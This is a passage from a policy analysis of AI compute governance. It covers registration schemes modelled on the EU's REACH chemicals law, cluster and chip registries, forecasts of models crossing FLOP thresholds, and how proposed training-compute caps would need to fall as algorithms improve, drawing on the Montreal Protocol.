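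In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI is worthwhile, partly because governments may regulate badly. They want any measure to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to do little harm itself if the feared risks never appear. A 15% cap meets neither condition, because it also restricts harmless research and imposes its full burden from the first day. Regular reporting fits their criteria better, and they also recommend giving the government and the public more insight into automated AI research. They and the cap's supporters therefore disagree more about what should trigger a limit than about reporting.

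Some of the access auditors would need is becoming available. Amodei wants federal law to require independent assessors inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. *AI #197* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had put forward plans for independent monitors at AI laboratories. None of these accounts mentions a duty to check how a company divides its compute, but people with that access would be well placed to do so.

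Outside checks would improve on what companies publish now. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 AI developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information provided.

No large developer appears to have published its research share. OpenAI's perplexity scores do not show how it divides its compute. Anthropic has said that it is moving well over a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, but that figure measures staff rather than compute. Its stock-market prospectus gives a total of $5.6 billion for compute in the second quarter of 2026. The prospectus also describes software that distributes Anthropic's workloads across its various chips, so the company may already have many of the records needed to calculate a split.

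## Extending registration from the largest actors to smaller ones

Most of the duties described so far fall on a handful of very large AI developers. A government that later wants information about more developers can bring in smaller companies by lowering its threshold on dates it announces in advance. The EU did this with chemicals between 2008 and 2018, starting with the ones companies made in the largest quantities. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, brings in smaller developers each year without any new deadline, because training runs keep growing.

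### How REACH staged its deadlines

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), came into force in 2007. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by submitting a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Article 5 of the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is headed "No data, no market" and bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU unless they have registered it.

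Applying this rule to everything at once would have forced companies to stop making thousands of existing chemicals. The EU spread the work over several deadlines to avoid overloading companies and officials, according to the preamble quoted in reachonline.eu's *phase-in substances*.

| Deadline | Yearly quantity per company | Substances | Dossiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | about 3,400 | about 20,000 |
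| June 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | about 3,000 | about 9,000 |
| June 2018 | 1 tonne or more | about 11,000 | about 33,000 |

Registration deadlines depended on hazard as well as quantity. Substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm were due for registration in 2010 from one tonne upwards, and those most toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes. The revoked US order on AI similarly set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

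Companies must also include more test data in the dossier when quantities reach 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that reaches a higher threshold must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs.

### Millions of pre-registrations

To qualify for the later deadlines, which could give them more than nine extra years to register, companies had to pre-register their existing substances between June and December 2008. Pre-registration was free, according to CMS's *Period of Pre-Registration of chemicals under REACH has begun*. ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008) warned that a company that missed this window had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier.

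The European Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations, according to Chemistry World. About a week after the deadline there were 2.6 million, most of which had arrived at the very end, according to ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January will not* (2008). Some came from companies that had no right to pre-register, and some concerned items that did not need registration. The list contained about 143,000 substances from 65,000 companies, and ECHA did not expect companies to register all the substances, according to European Rubber Journal's *ECHA updates list of pre-registered substances*.

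Companies registered far fewer substances than they had pre-registered. By the last deadline, 13,000 companies had submitted 88,300 dossiers on 21,550 substances, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). They filed about one dossier for every 30 pre-registrations, covering 15% of the listed substances. These totals do not separate companies that gave up a substance from those that had pre-registered only as a precaution.

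Officials had expected too few of the free forms, but ECHA overestimated how many of the expensive dossiers companies would submit in the last stage. *2018 registration deadline* (Viñas, 2018), published four months before that deadline, forecast up to 60,000 dossiers on up to 25,000 substances, roughly twice as many as companies submitted.

If joining a compute register early let a company keep training without a permit until 2029, developers would register runs they might never carry out, as a precaution. The regulator could discourage this by charging a fee or requiring evidence of a real plan, such as a contract for the chips.

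### Shared data and the cost to small firms

Companies that register the same substance must normally submit their test data together. One company, the lead registrant, files the shared studies, and the others add their own details. A company can file separately if sharing would cost too much or expose commercial secrets, or if it disagrees with the choice of data. Most separate filings seem to be inadequate, since almost all of the 13 that ECHA assessed in 2025 were deficient, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*.

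Data sharing prevented many duplicate animal tests, but companies had to spend time and money organising it. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) estimated that registration for the first two deadlines cost €2.3 to €2.6 billion, compared with a forecast of €1.7 billion. It attributed part of the difference to mandatory data sharing, which the forecast had left out.

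The evidence on small firms is mixed. In a survey for the Commission, small and medium-sized companies paid 5% to 8% more per substance than large ones in two quantity bands, but 28% less in the third. After the 2013 deadline, 36% of the smaller companies reported withdrawing substances, compared with 25% of the large ones. Among those that withdrew substances, 47% of the smaller companies and 35% of the large ones blamed the cost of registration.

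The last deadline nevertheless brought in mainly large companies. Smaller companies submitted only 16% of the completed registrations, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). ECHA's figures for the 2013 deadline put their share at 19%. Big chemical companies make many products in small amounts, so lowering the quantity threshold mostly brought in more of their products.

The same could happen with AI models. The developer with 100,000 chips could carry out about 125 training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a lower threshold per model might fill the register with entries from companies already on it. A government that wants to reach smaller developers should set the threshold per company, for example by yearly compute. It could also borrow the idea of a shared file, so that ten companies fine-tuning the same open model could all refer to its original developer's entry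 and describe only their own changes.

### Complete files with poor data

ECHA first checked whether each dossier was complete. A company could continue its business unless ECHA objected within three weeks of submission. For dossiers submitted in the two months before the deadline, ECHA had until three months after the deadline to object. By the end of August 2018, it had finished these checks for all 33,363 dossiers from the final stage and rejected about 1%. But a complete dossier can still contain a poor study, or one on the wrong material.

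For years the law required ECHA to examine the quality of only 5% of dossiers. The Commission's 2018 review reported that over half were deficient, but that can only mean over half of those ECHA had examined. The rate among all dossiers may be lower if ECHA concentrated on those it suspected were deficient, as it did in 2025.

German authorities screened 1,814 dossiers on chemicals produced in high volumes and first classed 58% as deficient, according to BMUV's *REACH Compliance*. Their 2018 report classed 32% as deficient, 31% as compliant and the rest as uncertain, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*. The deficient share therefore depends heavily on how reviewers treat doubtful cases, but even at 32%, many companies were selling chemicals without all the data the law required.

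Most companies corrected their dossiers when ECHA told them to. Of the 1,442 completed evaluations reported in an ECHA presentation, 1,235 ended with compliant information. In 2019 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. ECHA had checked 21% of full registrations by the end of 2023, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Checks More than 20 Percent of REACH Registration Dossiers for Compliance* (2024).

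Registers also go out of date. According to the Commission's review, only a quarter of companies routinely reviewed their dossiers, and half of all updates came after a request from ECHA.

An AI regulator could avoid much of this at first. With 15 companies on the register, officials can read every file, and they should probably do so before lowering the threshold.

### Developers, training runs or hardware

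A register of AI activity could list developers, training runs, or the hardware itself, either as single chips or as clusters.

| Entry | Number | How long it stays valid | How officials could find a missing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 to 15 above the largest thresholds | Years | Products, investors and staff |
| Training run | Several a year for each large developer | Weeks or months | With difficulty, unless the developer or its cloud company reports it |
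| Cluster | One or more for each large developer or cloud company | Years, with changes in size | Electricity use, heat and construction |
| Chip | 100,000 for the example developer alone | Until it fails or changes hands | Sales records, which may end at the first buyer |

Developers are the fewest and most stable of the actors, and the largest are easy to find because they sell well-known products. New York's register starts with the largest developers. A small company that trains models only for its own use would be harder to notice.

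For a cap on the size of training runs, the runs themselves are the most important thing to register, but they are also the hardest to find. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the revoked US order all lacked an independent way to check that companies had disclosed every relevant run. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies that disguise their work.

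Large clusters are easier to find from outside because they use more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so a developer running 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts. An electricity company would notice a 70-megawatt load but could mistake a 150-kilowatt one for an ordinary office or factory.

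It makes sense to register developers first and large clusters soon afterwards. Registered developers can then report training runs as they plan them, so there is no need for a separate register of runs, whose entries would expire within weeks.

The rule against selling unregistered products would work less well for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can use a model internally, including for further AI research, without selling it. Belfield suggests making access to chips the incentive instead, so that only developers that accept oversight could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Chip sellers and cloud companies would then have to check the register before supplying a large customer.

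Cloud companies could also help find developers approaching the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still avoid the warning by dividing its work among several cloud companies.

### Registries for clusters and chips

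The closest the United States came to a cluster registry was the reporting duty in the revoked 2023 order. A new registry could start at the same level and extend downwards in stages, as REACH did. The right stopping point depends on which training runs matter:

| Smallest cluster to register | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 3 days |
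| 10,000 H100s | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100s | about 8 years | 289 days |

Registering clusters of 10,000 chips covers most practical cases if the rule concerns runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the third stage becomes useful if it concerns runs of 10^25. The 16-H100 limit in Scher's proposal would cover much smaller clusters. A company could also train one model across several small clusters, so owners should have to add up the chips at all the sites they control.

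Belfield proposes a chip registry that would start with identifiers alone. Governments would then track each chip from owner to owner with random audits, and only later rely on features built into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine a registry with technical limits on what chips can do. Such a registry would also provide records to compare with location checks on chips.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that international proposals of this kind were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The compute laws in the EU, California and New York do not require a record of each chip. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Ansari notes that they do not by themselves let officials detect when chips are diverted through other countries.

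The main difficulty with registering individual chips is that companies already own a great many. Manufacturers can record new chips at the factory, but owners would have to list the old ones, much as chemical companies pre-registered existing substances. Owners would then have to update the entries constantly. A developer that has 100,000 chips and replaces 5% of them each year would have to report about 5,000 replacements, or 14 a day. In a registry of clusters, it would only occasionally have to update the total number of chips. A national government can reasonably start by registering clusters and add individual chips if smuggling or hidden sites become a serious problem.

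### How many models will cross each threshold

For a register of models, the choice of threshold largely determines the workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the source of the median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, estimated the numbers in three steps:

1. It assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed projection of 3.4-fold growth and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the projection.
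2. It assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.
3. It divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The researchers ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. In 90% of the results, the 2028 total was 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak test because the researchers built the method with data from those years.

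The true numbers could be higher, since the underlying database includes only notable models and the forecast covers only released ones. A particular law could cover fewer models. The EU's rules, for instance, do not apply to a model available only in China.

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, six of them from the previous two months, and two models above 10^26. At that pace, the number above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, more than the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast range of 32 to 64. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. The database lags several months behind releases, so a fair comparison with the 2026 forecasts won't be possible until 2027.

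### Fixed, rising and relative thresholds

The totals include every model since the first to cross the threshold, so the number of new models each year is a better measure of the yearly workload. The first three rows below are approximate because they are differences between the forecast's median totals.

| Threshold | New models in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 40 | 48 |
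| Above 10^26 FLOP | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 15 | 16 | 15 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest for companies to follow, but it gradually reaches smaller companies, and officials may not have planned for the extra work of registering them. A developer with 25,000 H100s needs 116 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If its capacity grows fourfold in a year, it will need only 29 days.

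A rising threshold limits that work. If training compute grows fourfold a year, raising the threshold tenfold about every 20 months would keep pace with the largest runs. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The EU AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for them.

A formula could also fail by raising the threshold faster than training compute grows. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest model's compute and rises fourfold a year, but the largest model's compute only doubles each year. After three years, the threshold will be 64 times as high and the largest model's compute only eight times as large. The threshold will then be 80% of the largest model's compute, and almost no model will have to register.

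A relative threshold adjusts to actual growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version in which the regulator sets the threshold for the next three months based on the largest existing model. If that model used 5×10^26 FLOP, a threshold at one-tenth would be 5×10^25, and the 29-day run in the example would have to be registered. If a rival then trained a model with 2×10^27 FLOP, the next threshold would be 2×10^26 and an identical run would be exempt, although the resulting model would be no less dangerous. The regulator's workload would be stable but is still hard to predict, with estimates ranging from 7 to 35 models in 2028. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

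Registration can use more than one threshold. REACH requires much more information about substances made in large quantities than about those made in small ones. An AI register could likewise require a short entry for every model above 10^25 FLOP and a full file only for those within a factor of ten of the largest. On the median forecast, officials would receive about 48 new entries in 2028 and have to study about 15 of them closely. Smaller developers would have little to fill in, and models that dropped out of the top group would stay on the register.

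## Setting the level of a cap and its later steps

A fixed registration threshold covers more developers over time, but a cap has to fall to stay equally strict, because better algorithms let companies train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Legislators therefore have to choose both a first level for the cap and a way of changing it. The best-known limit of this kind is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Governments first froze the use of ozone-depleting chemicals and then cut it in steps, which they later brought forward.

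### How the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) release chlorine in the upper atmosphere, and the chlorine destroys ozone. In the 1980s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. A country could therefore decide which CFCs to cut first, as long as the weighted total fell.

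Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 and chose 1986 as the baseline. They tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. For the five main CFCs, developed countries had to reach these levels from the years shown:

| Share of 1986 level allowed | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1989 | 1989 | 1989 |
| 80% | 1993 | – | – |
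| 50% | 1998 | 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | 1994 |
| 15% | – | 1997 | – |
| 0%, with a few exemptions | – | 2000 | 1996 |

The treaty's rules for changes made this speed possible. To change the dates or percentages for a chemical already on the list, the parties adopt an "adjustment". A two-thirds majority is enough if they cannot reach consensus, and the new figures bind every party about six months later without ratification. To add a chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels must review the science and the available technology at least every four years. A compute law could similarly allow a quick procedure for changing the level of the cap but require new legislation to change what the cap counts.

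Lowering a compute cap by the percentages in the 1987 Montreal Protocol would achieve very little. Suppose that a government caps single training runs at 10^26 FLOP, then lowers the cap by 20% after four years and to half its original level after nine. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a common estimate, a run at the final cap of 5×10^25 FLOP will achieve as much as a run of about 10^30 FLOP would have at the start. The cap would then allow results that initially required about 10,000 times the original limit.

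### Later dates for developing countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. Under the revised schedule, they froze their use of CFCs in July 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and stopped in 2010. Their baseline was average use from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Governments chose those years in advance, so a country could raise its baseline by using more in those years, but the per-person ceiling limited the gain.

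The parties used staggered dates again for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not destroy ozone. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to reduce them, and the Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019.

| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | India, several Gulf states and others |
|---|---|---|---|
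| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Further cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes part of the country's earlier limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of temporary substitutes, because many users were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

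Late starters are a bigger problem for a compute cap than for a CFC phase-out. A country that went on using CFCs for ten years did some additional damage, but the total still fell. With AI, one exempt country might train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, they expect the next country to need perhaps a couple of years. Countries that are far behind could therefore have later dates, but the delay would have to be much shorter than a decade.

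### Why substitutes mattered

Countries could accept a limit of zero because companies found other ways to do almost everything CFCs did. Hydrocarbons such as butane already worked in spray cans, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that parts needed no cleaning. Carmakers moved their air conditioning to HFC-134a in the early 1990s. The schedule in turn gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing substitutes, since their customers would soon have to buy them.

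The final cut came later where substitutes took longer to arrive. The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the use of CFCs in asthma inhalers to continue after 1996, until manufacturers had alternatives. The Kigali schedule ends at a cut of 80% or 85% because HFCs are still hard to replace in some uses.

The units also encourage substitution. Under Kigali, a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a company that replaces the first with the same amount of the second uses less than half as much of the national allowance. An equivalent unit for AI, which researchers call effective compute, would weight operations by what they achieve, so an operation would count for more in an efficient training method than in an inefficient one. There is no agreed table of weights for training methods, so a lawmaker who wants the same effect has to lower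 the cap itself.

### Proposed levels for AI

The caps researchers have proposed differ by a factor of 1,000. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide prohibition above 10^24 FLOP and advised governments to build the necessary institutions first if they could not impose the cap at once. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put the same figure into a draft treaty. By April 2025 Miotti and his co-authors had moved to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) also uses 10^27.

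*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU*, which shares an author with that paper, treats the figure as a prohibition. The current proposal with the lowest limits is the draft agreement by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

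| Proposal | Runs prohibited above | Permission or monitoring above | Hardware limits | Example developer reaches the prohibition in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No figure | 7 hours |
| Miotti and co-authors, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^19 | 289 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^20 | 289 days |
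| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 10^20 FLOP/s as an example | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100s | 7 hours |

The proposals with the two highest caps also limit hardware. The developer with 100,000 chips is exactly at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s and has ten times as much hardware as *A Narrow Path* would allow. *A Narrow Path* would permit a run of 10^27 FLOP, but the developer would first have to give up nine-tenths of its capacity, and the run would then take almost eight years.

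The effective level of a cap also depends on how it defines an operation. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

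### Why MIRI chose a limit below existing models

Like Belfield, MIRI argues for limiting compute instead of capabilities because tests of a finished model may come too late. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and scaling laws are not enough to determine this while algorithms and data keep improving. MIRI would therefore rather set the limit too low and lose some useful models.

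The chosen figure, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training at that scale costs about a million dollars. Some models near the frontier in 2025 had used more, such as DeepSeek-R1 with about 4×10^24 FLOP. MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP had achieved at the start, which is roughly the level of those models.

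Some arms control treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 4,000 warheads each. The Montreal Protocol instead began with a freeze. A freeze for AI would set the cap at the size of the largest training run so far. This would be easier for developers to accept than a lower cap, but it would leave no margin if the next efficiency gain proved dangerous.

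### The draft agreement's timetable

Under the MIRI draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so that nobody can benefit from newly discovered algorithms. The developer in the example would need approval for any run longer than about four minutes. It could keep serving customers with its existing models, even those above the limit, but could train each further for only about 42 minutes. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medicine.

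The draft sets several dates:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country must find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them.
- It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead.
- The parties must hold a review conference every three years.

The prohibition on large runs has no separate date, so it would presumably apply from the first day, before reporting begins. Phase-ins usually start with reporting. Scher and colleagues also discuss starting with the largest sites, for example by giving owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days and owners of more than 10,000 another 30. They warn that this would give countries more opportunity to hide chips.

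An appendix describes a slower path in six stages. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing information, then exchange yearly confidential reports and announce large runs in advance. Binding limits would come in the third stage and the full agreement in the fourth. The last two stages would be preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. None of the stages has a date, and Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical.

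### How the proposals would change their figures

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which lists later levels in advance, the proposals by Miotti, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues set up procedures for deciding them. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise gives a single set of figures for Aguirre and for *A Narrow Path*.

Miotti's 2023 treaty requires a conference to review the thresholds one year after entry into force and at least yearly after that. It says the thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve, but an international agency could lift the prohibition if it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely.

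In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But either government could block a reduction, and as long as algorithms improve, a cap left unchanged by a deadlock allows increasingly capable models. It would be safer to let the cap fall automatically by a formula unless both governments agreed to stop the reductions.

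Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold using capability tests. When a model matches the previous best result with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a developer gets the same test results with 4×10^25, the new cap might be 4×10^25, or lower with the safety margin they recommend. This approach relies on evidence rather than a forecast, but the panel can react only after someone has trained the more efficient model. A company would also have a reason to hide a gain in efficiency, since publishing it would lower the company's limit.

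A proposal on an online forum would instead raise the thresholds slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. If a cap stayed at 10^26 FLOP for two years while companies' compute grew fourfold a year, companies could follow its removal with runs 16 times as large. A daily increase of 0.38% would spread the same growth over the two years. At first, each day's increase would let the developer extend its 29-day run by under three hours. The proposal would also have an international board of experts vote on sharp reductions when someone discovers a more efficient method. Without those reductions, the cap would loosen faster than a fixed one, because the daily increases would add to the gains from algorithms.

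### How fast a cap has to fall

The required reduction follows from a short calculation. Let C(t) be the number of operations allowed after t years and g the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. Measured by what today's algorithms could achieve, the allowed compute is:

effective compute = C(t) × g^t

To keep this equal to the starting cap, C(0), the government has to divide the cap by g every year:

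C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

| Time since start | Cap if g = 3 | Run time for 100,000 chips | Cap if g = 6 | Run time for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 29 days | 10^26 | 29 days |
| 1 year | 3.3×10^25 | 10 days | 1.7×10^25 | 5 days |
| 2 years | 1.1×10^25 | 3 days | 2.8×10^24 | 19 hours |
| 3 years | 3.7×10^24 | 26 hours | 4.6×10^23 | 3 hours |

The usual source for g is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a g of 2.8, which most writers round to 3, and the range corresponds to values between 1.8 and 5.3. MIRI wrote that more recent data seemed to show a much faster trend, but MIRI did not give a number. A g of 6 is therefore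 better understood as a high case than as a measurement.

This uncertainty has large effects within a few years. Across the range from Ho and colleagues, the right cap after two years could be from 3.6×10^24 to 3.1×10^25 FLOP. If a government assumes a yearly factor of 3 and the true factor is 6, its cap will be four times too high after two years and eight times too high after three. If it assumes 6 and the true factor is 3, developers will be allowed only a quarter of the compute they should have after two years.

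Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule based on average progress would be too loose right after such a discovery. Like perplexity limits, estimates based on how well models predict text miss the gains made after pretraining.

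The government also has to decide how often to lower the cap. With yearly steps and a g of 3, the cap would be three times too loose by the end of each year, and companies would delay their largest runs until then. Quarterly cuts of 24% produce the same yearly reduction and give companies less reason to wait. The cap in force on a run's first day should apply to the whole run. Otherwise, a run that was legal when it started in late March could become illegal in April.

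This downward schedule conflicts with how governments usually adjust reporting thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would allow its threshold only to rise, so that officials can concentrate on the largest models. A law with both a register and a cap therefore needs a separate figure for each, since the register's threshold may have to rise while the cap falls.

### Whether a cap slows algorithmic progress

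If a cap also slowed the search for better algorithms, g would be smaller and the cap could fall more slowly. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, had used. For each one, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

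Many important ideas needed very little compute. The original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which the developer in the example could perform in one second. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any compute, because they sped up an existing calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

Barnett then compared a cap on the operations a researcher or company may use in a given period with a cap on the speed of the hardware it may own. The two caps would block different research. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory demands of training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A cap on operations would have allowed it, but a hardware cap of eight H100s would have ruled it out.

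About half of the innovations could still have appeared under very strict caps that limited each one to the compute used to train GPT-2, around 2×10^21 FLOP, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that US chip export controls slow it in rival countries.

The true effect could well be larger, because the papers report successful experiments and leave out most of the failures, and testing an idea on a large model often takes far more compute than the first demonstration. Barnett also had no data on the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. But the effect could also be smaller, because researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Half of the innovations may also account for much more or much less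 than half of the progress, since Barnett did not measure how useful each one was. If all contributed equally, losing half of them would reduce a g of 3 to about 1.7, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3×10^25 after two years instead of 1.1×10^25.

The study is also weaker evidence about a cap on a company's research share than it may seem, because Barnett checked each idea against the limit separately. A company that loses three-quarters of its research chips can still run almost any of these experiments, but it can try fewer ideas at a time.

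Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that needed a substantial number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. This prediction is untested and extends a trend from only 36 cases.

### Lowering a cap without a substitute

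Manufacturers that gave up CFCs could make equally good refrigerators without destroying ozone. A developer short of compute can use better algorithms instead, but it can then build the same kind of model with the same risks, as if chemists had found a new refrigerant that damaged ozone as much as CFCs did but wasn't on the treaty's list. Better algorithms therefore undermine a compute cap, whereas the Montreal Protocol could leave chemists free to look for alternatives and depended on them finding some.

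Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit much of the research itself, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If it worked, g would approach 1 and the cap could stay where it was. The ban would be far more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty, and it would also stop research that mainly makes AI cheaper to use.

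Under a cap, customers could keep using existing models, and companies could build specialised systems for tasks such as medical imaging with much less compute. These partial substitutes for larger models would reduce what the public would lose under the cap. They would do less for developers, whose investors expect more capable general models, so pressure to raise the cap would continue.

A government that does not restrict research can still lower a cap for a while, but the cap will eventually be too low to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hidden facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to disguise them, and much harder to find below that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the cap fell by a factor of g each year, then after two years the same cluster could exceed it in 11 months with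 a g of 3, or in under three months with a g of 6. Unless officials already know where the smaller clusters are, a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls with algorithmic progress is probably enforceable for only about two years.

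## Deciding how much notice to give

A long notice period gives developers time to rush to train models before the cap takes effect. It also weakens the cap, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP announced a year ahead will allow results on its first day that needed 3×10^26 FLOP when it was announced. To make the cap as strict as it intended, the government would have to announce a first cap of about 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

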